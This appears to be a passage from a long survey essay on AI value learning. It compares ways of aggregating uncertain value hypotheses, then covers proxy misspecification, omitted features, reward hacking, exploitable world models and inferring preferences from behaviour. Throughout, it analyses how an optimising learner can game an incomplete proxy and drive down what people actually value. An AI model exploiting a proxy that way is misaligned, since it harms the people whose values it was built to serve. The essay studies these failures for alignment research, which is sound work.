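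| Plan | V (weight 0.30) | Second hypothesis (0.35) | Third hypothesis (0.35) | Weighted average | Lowest score | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** | **0.60** |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0.70** | 0 | 0 |

The learner computes the weighted product by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. A learner that maximises the average picks B, although B achieves nothing that people wanted. It would pick A if it used worst-case planning or maximised the weighted product instead. The average is higher for A only if V has a weight above 40 percent.

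### A weight is a rate of exchange

Demski pointed out that a hypothesis's weight only sets the rate at which the learner trades it off against the others. A weight of 30 percent therefore doesn't guarantee a hypothesis anything like 30 percent of what it calls for. With 0.30 on V and 0.70 on the rest, the learner will give up a point on V for anything more than about 0.43 points on all the others. If such trades remain available, it will keep making them until the score on V reaches zero.

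Demski estimated that V needs a weight of more than one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose V has weight *w* and some available plan scores 1 on V. In the worst case, that plan scores 0 on everything else, so its average is *w*. A rival plan that scores 0 on V and 1 on everything else averages 1 − *w*, which is higher whenever *w* is below one half.

Above one half, V has some protection. The learner's chosen plan must have an average of at least *w*, or the learner would have picked the best plan for V instead. The other hypotheses can contribute at most 1 − *w* to that average. If *v* is the chosen plan's score on V, then

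$$wv + (1-w) \geq w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \geq 2 - \frac{1}{w}$$

Giving V a weight of 0.6 guarantees it a score of at least 0.33, and a weight of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.89. These figures assume that every hypothesis is scored on the same scale. If scores on the other hypotheses could reach 100, V would need a weight of more than 0.99 to guarantee any score above zero.

Demski did not expect the worst case to be typical. The learner gives a hypothesis a high weight because it fits what people have said and done, so the leading hypotheses should agree with V about a lot. He thought this overlap might lead to a guarantee, but he didn't have one.

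One commenter replied that if a plan scored terribly under even one plausible hypothesis, the learner would have a strong reason to ask people about it first. Demski agreed that the learner would investigate, but only until further questions were no longer worth asking. It would then optimise whatever mixture of hypotheses remained. He expected those hypotheses to agree about familiar plans and to differ much more about unfamiliar ones. There are also far more unfamiliar plans, so a strong search could find some that score extremely well on most of the hypotheses and very badly on V.

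### When going all in is reasonable

Armstrong defended averaging, up to a point, in *When Goodharting is optimal*. In his example, a robot can move between a left, a centre and a right square. Each turn on the left square is worth a point under one hypothesis, and each turn on the right square is worth a point under the other. The robot assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 50.1 percent and the second 49.9 percent, so it goes to the left square and never leaves.

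Going all in on the likelier hypothesis can be the better policy, even though a very small difference then has a very large effect. Consider two people, one who cares only about the left square and one who cares only about the right, who have to agree on a policy before they know which hypothesis will be likelier. If the robot goes all in, each person has an even chance of getting every turn, or half the turns on average. If it alternates between the squares, it spends half its time crossing the centre square, and each person gets only a quarter of the turns. Both would accept the all-in policy beforehand, although one will regret it later.

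The agreement is fair only if V is as likely as its rivals to come out ahead, which it won't be if the learner favours simple hypotheses and V is complicated. Separately, Armstrong thinks people fear the all-in policy because they know things about their values that the example leaves out.

Averaging can sacrifice the right hypothesis when another is easier to satisfy. Suppose the right hypothesis, V, has a weight of 0.9 and its score rises by one point for each hour of work spent on it, while a cruder hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and its score rises by twenty points. An hour spent on V adds 0.9 to the average and an hour spent on the other adds 2, so a learner that maximizes the average ignores the hypothesis it is 90 percent sure of.

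Hypotheses can also conflict or overlap. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 points per turn under the "left" hypothesis and 0.5 under the "right" one. It averages about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes to the new square and does fairly well under both hypotheses. If the new square is instead worth 1.5 under "left" and −0.1 under "right", it averages about 0.70. The robot still goes there, but if "right" is correct, it does worse than if it had done nothing.

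### Diminishing returns

Armstrong's example leaves out diminishing returns, the omission he discusses at most length. People value the first part of most good things more than the last, so they would consider a world with twice as much friendship and no fun worse than a world with both. In the example, though, the thousandth turn on the left square is worth as much as the first.

Suppose the robot divides its effort, with a share *x* going to the left square, and that each hypothesis values effort by its square root. If *p* is the weight on "left", the robot maximises

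$$p\sqrt{x} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-x}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

At *p* = 0.501, the robot puts 50.2 percent of its effort into the left square and 49.8 percent into the right. Its average score is 0.71, compared with 0.50 for putting all its effort into one square. Armstrong shows that much weaker diminishing returns also have a large effect. If the value of each further turn on a square falls only with the logarithm of the turns already spent there, and later turns count for a little less than earlier ones, the robot returns to both squares infinitely often.

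Diminishing returns don't guarantee V a good result, however. At odds of 90 to 10, the square-root rule gives the less likely hypothesis only 1.2 percent of the effort and a score of 0.11. The learner also has to know how quickly returns diminish under each hypothesis. One reader of Armstrong's post worried that the hypotheses whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate the average, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. V's score is the square root of the effort spent on it, while the other's rises by one point per unit of effort without limit. The learner will then spend a quarter of a unit on V and everything else on the other, so V gets 25 percent of the effort if the learner has one unit to spend and 0.25 percent if it has 100.

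### The shape of the trade-off

These cases are easier to compare on a graph that plots each plan's score on one hypothesis horizontally and its score on the other vertically. The best available plans form a curve, along which the learner can raise one score only by lowering the other. Plans with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The plan with the highest average is the last available plan the line touches as it moves outwards with its slope fixed.

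With square-root returns, the curve bulges outwards. An even split of effort scores about 0.71 on both hypotheses, and a small change in the weights moves the best plan a short way along the curve. With constant returns, the curve is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The best plan is at one end unless the weights are exactly equal, so a small change in the weights can move the learner from one extreme to the other. If the curve sags inwards, a plan in the dip never has the highest average. For example, a plan that scores 0.4 on both hypotheses averages 0.4 whatever the weights are, while one of the two extremes always averages at least 0.5.

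Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a similar graph to criticise averaging. They find it intuitive that if one theory considers a plan barely conscionable, a compromise is more appropriate, even when it lies in the graph's dip.

### What philosophers do about moral uncertainty

Newberry and Ord are concerned with people rather than machines. Someone may be unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat and still have to choose dinner. The most widely supported answer among philosophers, which closely resembles Dewey's rule, is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a particular moral theory. MacAskill and Ord (2018) note in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that people often treated this approach as the default view but had offered little positive argument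 for it. The paper sets out to supply some.

A simpler alternative to averaging is to follow only the most probable theory. In Newberry and Ord's example, someone is 90 percent confident in utilitarianism, which judges actions by total well-being, and 10 percent confident in egoism. If she divides her confidence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions, each gets 9 percent, and egoism becomes the most probable theory. A value learner with many near-duplicate hypotheses would have the same problem. Averaging avoids it because the weights of the duplicates add up.

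But averaging requires a common scale, and moral theories do not provide one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss this problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Suppose someone is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 percent to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If she assumes that both theories value a life equally, then under averaging she should not lie even to save billions of people. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a very improbable theory determines the decision because it assigns such high stakes.

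### Putting hypotheses on one scale

Normalisation rescales the hypotheses before they are averaged, so that none dominates just because its numbers are large. Armstrong considers it a clear solution for hypotheses that are too easy to satisfy, although every method distorts the comparison a little. The simplest method assigns 0 to each hypothesis's worst option and 1 to its best.

Range normalisation can itself produce fanatical results. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, Sophie could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Because almost every option is at the top or bottom of the absolute view's scale, range normalisation makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony,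 so Sophie must tell the truth.

They tentatively prefer to give each theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread over all the options. This shrinks the scale of theories that sort everything into two groups and stretches the scale of theories under which most options are about equal and a few are extreme. The stretching could be dangerous for a value learner with a strong search. Suppose V has a weight of 0.9 and scores half of 10,000 plans at 1 and half at 0. A rival hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 scores one plan at 1, another at 0 and the rest at 0.5. After variance normalisation, switching from a plan with a score of 1 under V and 0.5 under the rival to the rival's top-scoring plan adds 7.1 to the average through the rival. If the new plan scores 0 under V, the switch subtracts only 1.8 through V, so the learner makes it. With 100 plans, the gain would be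 only 0.7 and the learner would keep the original plan.

Normalisation can also make the decision depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a charity administrator who is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient animals do. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs. The other two show the results of range normalisation without and then with the rat experiments, assuming equal confidence in both views.

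| Proposal | All sentient animals matter | Only humans matter | Average without the rat experiments | Average with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | **0.93** |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | **0.70** | 0.91 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last proposal is worse than cash transfers under both views. But adding it stretches the "all animals" scale so much that the other proposals score almost the same on it, and the decision changes from disease eradication to cash. Anyone who could add hopeless options to the list could influence the outcome. To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring such options when setting the scale.

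A learner could also set the scale across every choice it might ever face instead of rescaling for each decision. A decision can then have high stakes under one hypothesis and low stakes under another, and the learner avoids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But this scale is much harder to calculate. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can still recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory under consideration.

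### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Worst-case planning ignores the weights, so it protects V even when V is unlikely, but it also protects every other hypothesis on the list. If the tidying robot assigns one chance in a million to the hypothesis that moving any object is a catastrophe worth −1,000, it will never move anything again.

One alternative is to minimise the largest regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret as the difference between what a policy achieves in a possible environment and the best that any policy could achieve there. In the example with plans A and B, A's largest regret is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, so this rule also picks A. The rule works better than worst-case planning when a strange hypothesis gives every plan a terrible score, because a plan's regret is small when no other plan would do much better. But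 it doesn't help the robot that avoids moving things in case doing so is catastrophic. Under that hypothesis, staying still would avoid the catastrophe, so moving something has a large regret.

Designers can tell the learner to ignore hypotheses below some probability, such as 5 percent. The weights then matter again, but abruptly, since V has full protection at 5.1 percent and none at 4.9 percent.

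There are also rules between the average and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one from a formula with an adjustable number β:

$$-\beta \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-u_i/\beta}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the weight of a hypothesis and *uᵢ* is the plan's score under it. The result approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Plan A scores 0.60 at any β. Plan B scores 0.64 at β = 2 and 0.58 at β = 1, so the choice between them depends on how cautious the designers make the system.

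### Multiplying scores

Demski mentioned the weighted product as a rule under which it would never be worth reducing one hypothesis to zero for the sake of the others, although he expected it to have problems of its own. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied essentially the same rule. They treated moral theories like parties to a negotiation and used a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option *a* with the highest value of

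$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

where *dᵢ* is the disagreement point, the score under theory *i* if the negotiations failed. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of *uᵢ*(*a*) − *dᵢ*. The rule therefore adds diminishing returns to every hypothesis. Under constant returns, it would have Armstrong's robot divide its time 50.1 to 49.9.

The product rules out plans that score zero on V, but a plan that scores quite low can still win. If plan B scored 0.2 on V instead of 0, its weighted product would be 0.62 and it would beat plan A.

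The result also depends heavily on the disagreement point, which the designers must choose because a value learner has no actual negotiations that could break down. If they set it at −1 for every hypothesis instead of 0, plan A's product becomes 1.60 and plan B's becomes 1.62, so the learner sacrifices V even though neither plan has changed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, such as the lowest available score under each theory or the result of doing nothing, and find none of them uniquely compelling.

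The weighted product can also favour a gamble that is certain to leave one hypothesis with a score of zero. Suppose a safe plan scores 0.4 on each of two equally likely hypotheses. The learner could instead toss a coin between two other plans, one scoring 1 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, and the other scoring the reverse. The coin toss has an expected score of 0.5 on each hypothesis, so the weighted product favours it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about a donor who can't decide between poverty relief and animal welfare. The rule lets him split his money, which many people want to do, but it ranks tossing a coin and giving everything to one cause just as highly.

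The rule's advice can also depend on how the learner divides up its decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in two theories that disagree about both choices, but a different choice is important under each theory. If she decides both together, she can follow each theory on its important choice, for a score of 9 under both. If she decides them separately, the rule has her toss a coin each time, for an average of 0 under both.

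A zero score under a single absurd hypothesis can still make a plan's whole product zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking recommendations, deals with this by raising very low scores to a small positive floor before multiplying. With a floor of 0.01, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can lower a plan's product by only about half a percent. V, with its weight of 0.30, still lowers plan B's product to 0.25, so the learner still chooses plan A. But the floor also hides the difference between a plan that is worthless under V and one that is far worse.

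Greaves and Cotton-Barratt first tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of normalised averaging. In the version they published in 2024, they call whether it is inferior an open question.

### A parliament of hypotheses

Newberry and Ord develop a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the decision-maker imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. The decision-maker actually takes the option with the most votes, so that an unpopular option can't win by luck.

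In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She assigns 40 percent probability to the theory that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to one that also counts other vertebrates, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to one that forbids pork. Her most probable theory favours the pie, while the linguine is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly opposes.

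A parliament does not need a common scale, and a theory gets no extra delegates because it assigns enormous stakes to every choice. But the majority's preferences can form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Delegates could avoid this by settling a lifetime's choices in one session, but that would be impossibly complicated. Newberry and Ord also admit that fully specifying the parliament might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

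| Rule | What it protects | What it costs | New loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The overall score, if the weights and scales are right | Can reduce V to zero | A hypothesis with huge stakes or easy points takes over |
| Normalised average | Hypotheses with modest numbers | Needs a choice of scale | Irrelevant or extreme options distort the scale |
| Worst case | Every hypothesis on the list | Gives up large gains under likely hypotheses | One absurd hypothesis blocks every useful plan |
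| Weighted product | Each hypothesis against a score of zero | Needs a disagreement point | A shifted zero point, or a gamble between extremes |
| Parliament | Minorities with something to trade | Hard to specify, and can go in circles | Control over the agenda |

The rules that use weights also require those weights to stay the same across options. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a robot choosing between two rooms. The robot's confidence in utilitarianism is 0.2 when it considers the left room and 0.6 when it considers the right, with the rest going to a duty-based theory. Suppose utilitarianism scores the left room at 10 and the right at 9, and the duty-based theory scores them at 1 and 0. The left room is better under both theories, but the right room has the higher weighted average, 5.4 to 2.8.

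### Tests of the rules

Researchers have tested few of these rules on AI systems. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), trained simple agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley to save several people but harms someone else by doing so. When they gave theories a limited number of votes, the more probable theory won a single decision however much was at stake under the other. If the agent expected a second decision with unknown stakes, it saved votes when the first had low stakes. A method based on variance responded to the stakes even in a single decision.

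*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tested diminishing returns on Gemma 2B, a small language model. Developers often train models on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, so an answer with +3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness gets the same total as one with +0.5 for each. The researchers doubled negative harmlessness scores and replaced each positive score *r* with log(*r* + 1), which changes the totals to about −2.6 and 0.8.

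Another AI model compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it judged the new model's answers more harmless 75 percent of the time and more helpful 52 percent. The doubled penalty seems to have mattered more than the logarithm. Without the doubled penalty, helpfulness fell sharply because the model avoided answering questions, whereas removing the logarithm made only a modest difference. Helpfulness and harmlessness were separate goals, not rival hypotheses about one goal, so the test supports scoring with diminishing returns more than any particular way of handling uncertainty.

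*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) came closer to a working parliament. A language model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. GPT-4.1 played 12 games under two message conditions. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at some group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone.

The vetoes prevented harm, but they mostly led to no agreement. In 60 further games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four available plans would have benefited everyone. The representative who made the offer knew all the payoffs and that the offer needed three yes votes, but the groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement in only six games. When Ali also showed that representative how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of such agreements rose to 31.

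## When the right values are not among the hypotheses

A parliament, like the other rules for combining hypotheses, can protect V from being outvoted only if V is on the learner's list. The assumption that the correct hypothesis is on the list is called realizability, and many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski calls the assumption unrealistic for a machine in the real world. The machine is a small part of that world, so the world is much more complicated than any set of hypotheses the machine could use. He also questions whether people have a single true utility function that a list could contain.

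### Confidence without a correct hypothesis

Suppose the tidying robot is learning how often the household wants the living-room door closed at night. It considers two hypotheses: three evenings in four, chosen at random, or one in four, also at random. In fact, the household closes the door whenever the baby is asleep, and the robot has no concept of a sleeping baby. The baby is asleep on half of the evenings, unpredictably.

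A closed door is three times as likely under "three in four" as under "one in four", so each closed door triples the odds in favour of "three in four", and each open door divides them by three. After 100 evenings, the numbers of closed and open doors will typically differ by ten or so, which puts the odds at about 3¹⁰, or 59,000 to one. The robot is then almost certain of one hypothesis, but which one depends on chance. Later evenings can reverse the difference, so the robot will keep switching between the two however long it watches. Demski mentions this kind of oscillation as a standard problem for Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are all wrong.

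If the baby is asleep on 60 percent of evenings, the robot does settle on a hypothesis, "three in four". It is more than 99 percent sure once closed doors outnumber open ones by five. After 100 evenings the difference will be about 20, and the odds in favour of "three in four" will be about 3.5 billion to one. This is the less bad of two wrong hypotheses, and the robot becomes more confident of it every week. Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses with one another, so a learner can be very sure of one that predicts badly.

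### Features that the learner leaves out

The sleeping baby is an omitted feature, something V depends on that none of the hypotheses include. In the earlier example of a person whose well-being is V = *x* + 2*y*, raising *x* from 2 to 10 took V from 22 to 30, but raising it to 20 left nothing for *y* and brought V down to 20. Now suppose a value learner is in charge, and all its hypotheses depend on *x* alone, such as V being *x*, 3*x*, or the square root of *x*. Every hypothesis ranks *x* = 20 highest, so the learner chooses that plan, and it would make the same choice if it used worst-case planning or multiplied the scores.

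In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general theorem about such omissions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and V rises whenever any one of them rises. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and raising any of them draws on the same limited resources. The robot raises a fixed proxy U as far as it can. U rises with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. V, U and resource use all vary continuously with the attributes.

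They first show that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it without affecting U and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U includes.

This isn't necessarily harmful, so the main theorem needs a further condition. For any level of V, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If this holds, a robot with an incomplete proxy can drive V below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee no longer covers every incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds. For example, it holds if V and the resources used are both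 sums of separate contributions from each attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best system would score 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the system ends up scoring about 7.1 on each and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1. They found that V eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

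### How much the theorem explains

The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the proofs but disagreed about their significance. One thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that V, U and the cost all rise with every attribute, and that a quick reader might think the results showed more than they did.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* criticises compactness more specifically, as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem only describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall far enough. In Neth's example, V is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. With the best use of resources, each could reach about 3.3. Maximising happiness brings it to about 4.25 and beauty to zero. Compactness holds whether someone starts with 3 of each or 2 of each, but the first person loses and the second gains slightly.

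Compactness is too strong an assumption because it rules out any V with a lower limit. The theorem doesn't apply if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but maximising happiness alone would still sacrifice beauty in that case.

Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. The person with V = *x* + 2*y* meets this condition, since V starts at 22 and can't exceed 20 once *y* is zero. If they had started with *x* = 2 and *y* = 4, V would have been 10, and optimising the same proxy would have raised it to 20.

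This example does not meet the compactness condition, and Neth uses the same V to show that an incomplete proxy can be harmless. A learner that saw only *y* would put all 20 units into *y*, which gives the highest possible V, 40. The harm therefore depends on which feature is missing and on how well off people already are. Actual Balance is more believable than compactness for most of the things people care about. But as Neth acknowledges, it only concerns where optimisation ends up, not how long a proxy keeps doing good before then.

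Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two remedies. In the first, the robot would keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy U would be a real gain in V. In the second, people would keep replacing the proxy so that it always included whatever mattered most at the time. One reviewer objected that a robot told to keep a tree's height constant would have to keep cutting it. The reviewer added that people would need to know V to tell which attributes matter most, and in that case they could simply give V to the robot.

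### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Some proxies leave things out and are still safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order to V. Such a proxy may still rank two policies as equal when V ranks one above the other.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

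| Value of attic, bedroom and kitchen under V | Value under the proxy | Can a higher proxy score mean a lower V? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, by cleaning only the attic instead of the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, by cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen |

As a rule of thumb, designers can leave out details that matter less in total than any single detail they include.

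Even the safe proxies in the table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, cleaning only the attic scores 1 under the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a 90 percent chance scores 0.9. Under V, the same two policies score 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the robot can choose from all random policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as V does and those that give every policy the same score. Limiting the robot to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies with only a little randomness, doesn't change this.

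With a finite set of policies, they found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line. If the policies differed only in how often the robot cleaned the attic, they would lie on one line, and any proxy that isn't constant would prefer either more cleaning or less. It would therefore either agree with V completely or contradict it completely.

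Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but they call their definition "arguably too strict". Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference in V is tiny or no search would ever find the better policy. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue a solution. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires a definition to specify which proxies are reasonable and how low V must fall before the result counts as hacking.

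A value learner also needs a model of what its actions will lead to, and similar problems arise if that model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable with a large set of policies, and restricting the robot to a finite set guarantees a safe proxy but not a safe model. A learner could therefore have exactly the right V and still prefer the worse plan.

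### Preferences and mistakes

A learner that infers values from behaviour also has to make assumptions about people. Suppose the robot's owner spends an hour looking for his passport before every trip. He probably wants to find it quickly and is bad at filing, but to conclude this the robot has to separate what he wants from his mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person values. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function *R* for what the person wants, and a planner *p* that turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's policy, a pair is compatible with it when *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

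| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly sensible but forgetful | Finding the passport quickly | He makes mistakes |
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, including the search |
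| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it |
| The first planner, given the opposite of any reward | The opposite of the first reward | He wants the search to take as long as possible and fails |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, so even if the robot knew what the owner would do in every possible situation, it would have no evidence for one pair over another.

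Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few extra instructions are enough to calculate π from any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The middle three pairs in the table need only π and a few instructions, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The sensible pair has to divide the behaviour into wants and biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue takes a longer program. The reversed pair in the last row only adds two minus signs to the sensible pair, so it is about as simple.

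The argument is partly informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect their result to hold in any reasonable language, but nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

Being cautious doesn't help much either. If the robot can't rule out any reward, the most it could lose under any policy is at least half of what it could lose under the worst one. Suppose it has two options, and each might be worth anything from −1 to 1. Picking the wrong one could leave it 2 points worse off than picking the other. Tossing a coin reduces the largest expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better.

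People can interpret one another and often reach similar conclusions, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A machine would need such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because no amount of observation can supply them.

### Learning with the wrong model of people

In practice, designers choose a planner for the learner to assume. Inverse reward design, for instance, assumes the designer usually writes a good reward but sometimes makes a mistake. A common assumption for observed behaviour is Boltzmann rationality, under which people are more likely to choose actions they value more, and their mistakes are random.

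People often repeat the same mistake. Suppose the owner starts every search for his passport in the kitchen drawer, although he keeps it in the desk. The robot considers two hypotheses, that he values starting at the desk two points more than starting at the drawer, or two points less. Under the formula that reward models use, someone with a two-point preference chooses the better option 88 percent of the time. After ten trips that all begin at the drawer, the odds are about 485 million to one that he prefers starting there. The robot makes this error because it treats one bad habit as ten independent choices, and none of its hypotheses includes the habit.

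Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how far such errors can go. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for inferring a reward from behaviour. Suppose a function *g* describes how people really turn rewards into behaviour, while the learner assumes a different function *f*. The learner looks for a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under *f*. Skalse and Abate call *f* robust to this mistake, up to an error of ε, if

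$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \leq \varepsilon$$

for all the rewards under consideration. Here *R*₂ is the true reward, *R*₁ is what the learner infers, and *d* is the distance between them. They add some technical conditions, such as that the learner never sees behaviour its model considers impossible.

A reward of +0.01 for tidying and one of −0.01 are numerically very close, but they call for opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure of distance between rewards that is zero only when the two rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

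*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the standard models of human behavior. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any misspecification, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. But none of them tolerates a wrong discount rate, which is how much less people care about the future than the present. Suppose ten minutes of filing today would save a robot's owner 15 minutes of searching next month, but he counts next month's minutes at half value. The time saved is worth only 7.5 minutes to him today, so he doesn't file. If the robot assumes he counts all minutes equally, it will wrongly conclude that avoiding the search is worth less than ten minutes to him, and watching him put off filing for another year will only make it more confident.

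In a comment under Armstrong's proposal for defeating Goodhart's law, Charlie Steiner argued that it would not be enough to let the learner consider many models of people and keep whichever predicts best. The best predictor would be something like a microscopic simulation of the person, which does not represent wants at all. He called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem. If designers rule out one bad model of people, the learner adopts the next one that predicts well, much as a search moves from a forbidden plan to its nearest variant. Steiner suggested scoring models on other criteria besides predictive accuracy, but he said those criteria were still poorly defined.

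### Complex values and simple hypotheses

A learner can include V among its hypotheses and still treat it as practically impossible. Learners that consider a very large number of hypotheses usually favour simple ones, since a complicated enough hypothesis can fit almost any data. A standard method halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description.

Suppose a crude account of tidiness takes 200 bits to describe and V takes 1,200. The odds against V then start at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Each evening on which V predicts the household's reaction twice as well as the crude account halves those odds, so it takes about a thousand such evenings to make them even. If the two accounts differ on only one evening in a thousand, that will take more than 2,700 years. If they never differ in the situations the learner sees, the odds stay at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one.

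The learner can do better by learning V one piece at a time. If a rule about jigsaws adds 20 bits of complexity and gains one bit of evidence every tenth evening, the evidence will offset the added complexity after 200 evenings. An equally complex rule that matters only once in ten years will take 200 years. The learner therefore acquires the common parts of V long before the rare ones, and a strong search is likely to find plans for which the rare parts matter. Designers could weaken the preference for simplicity, but the learner would then need more evidence to rule out complicated hypotheses that are wrong.

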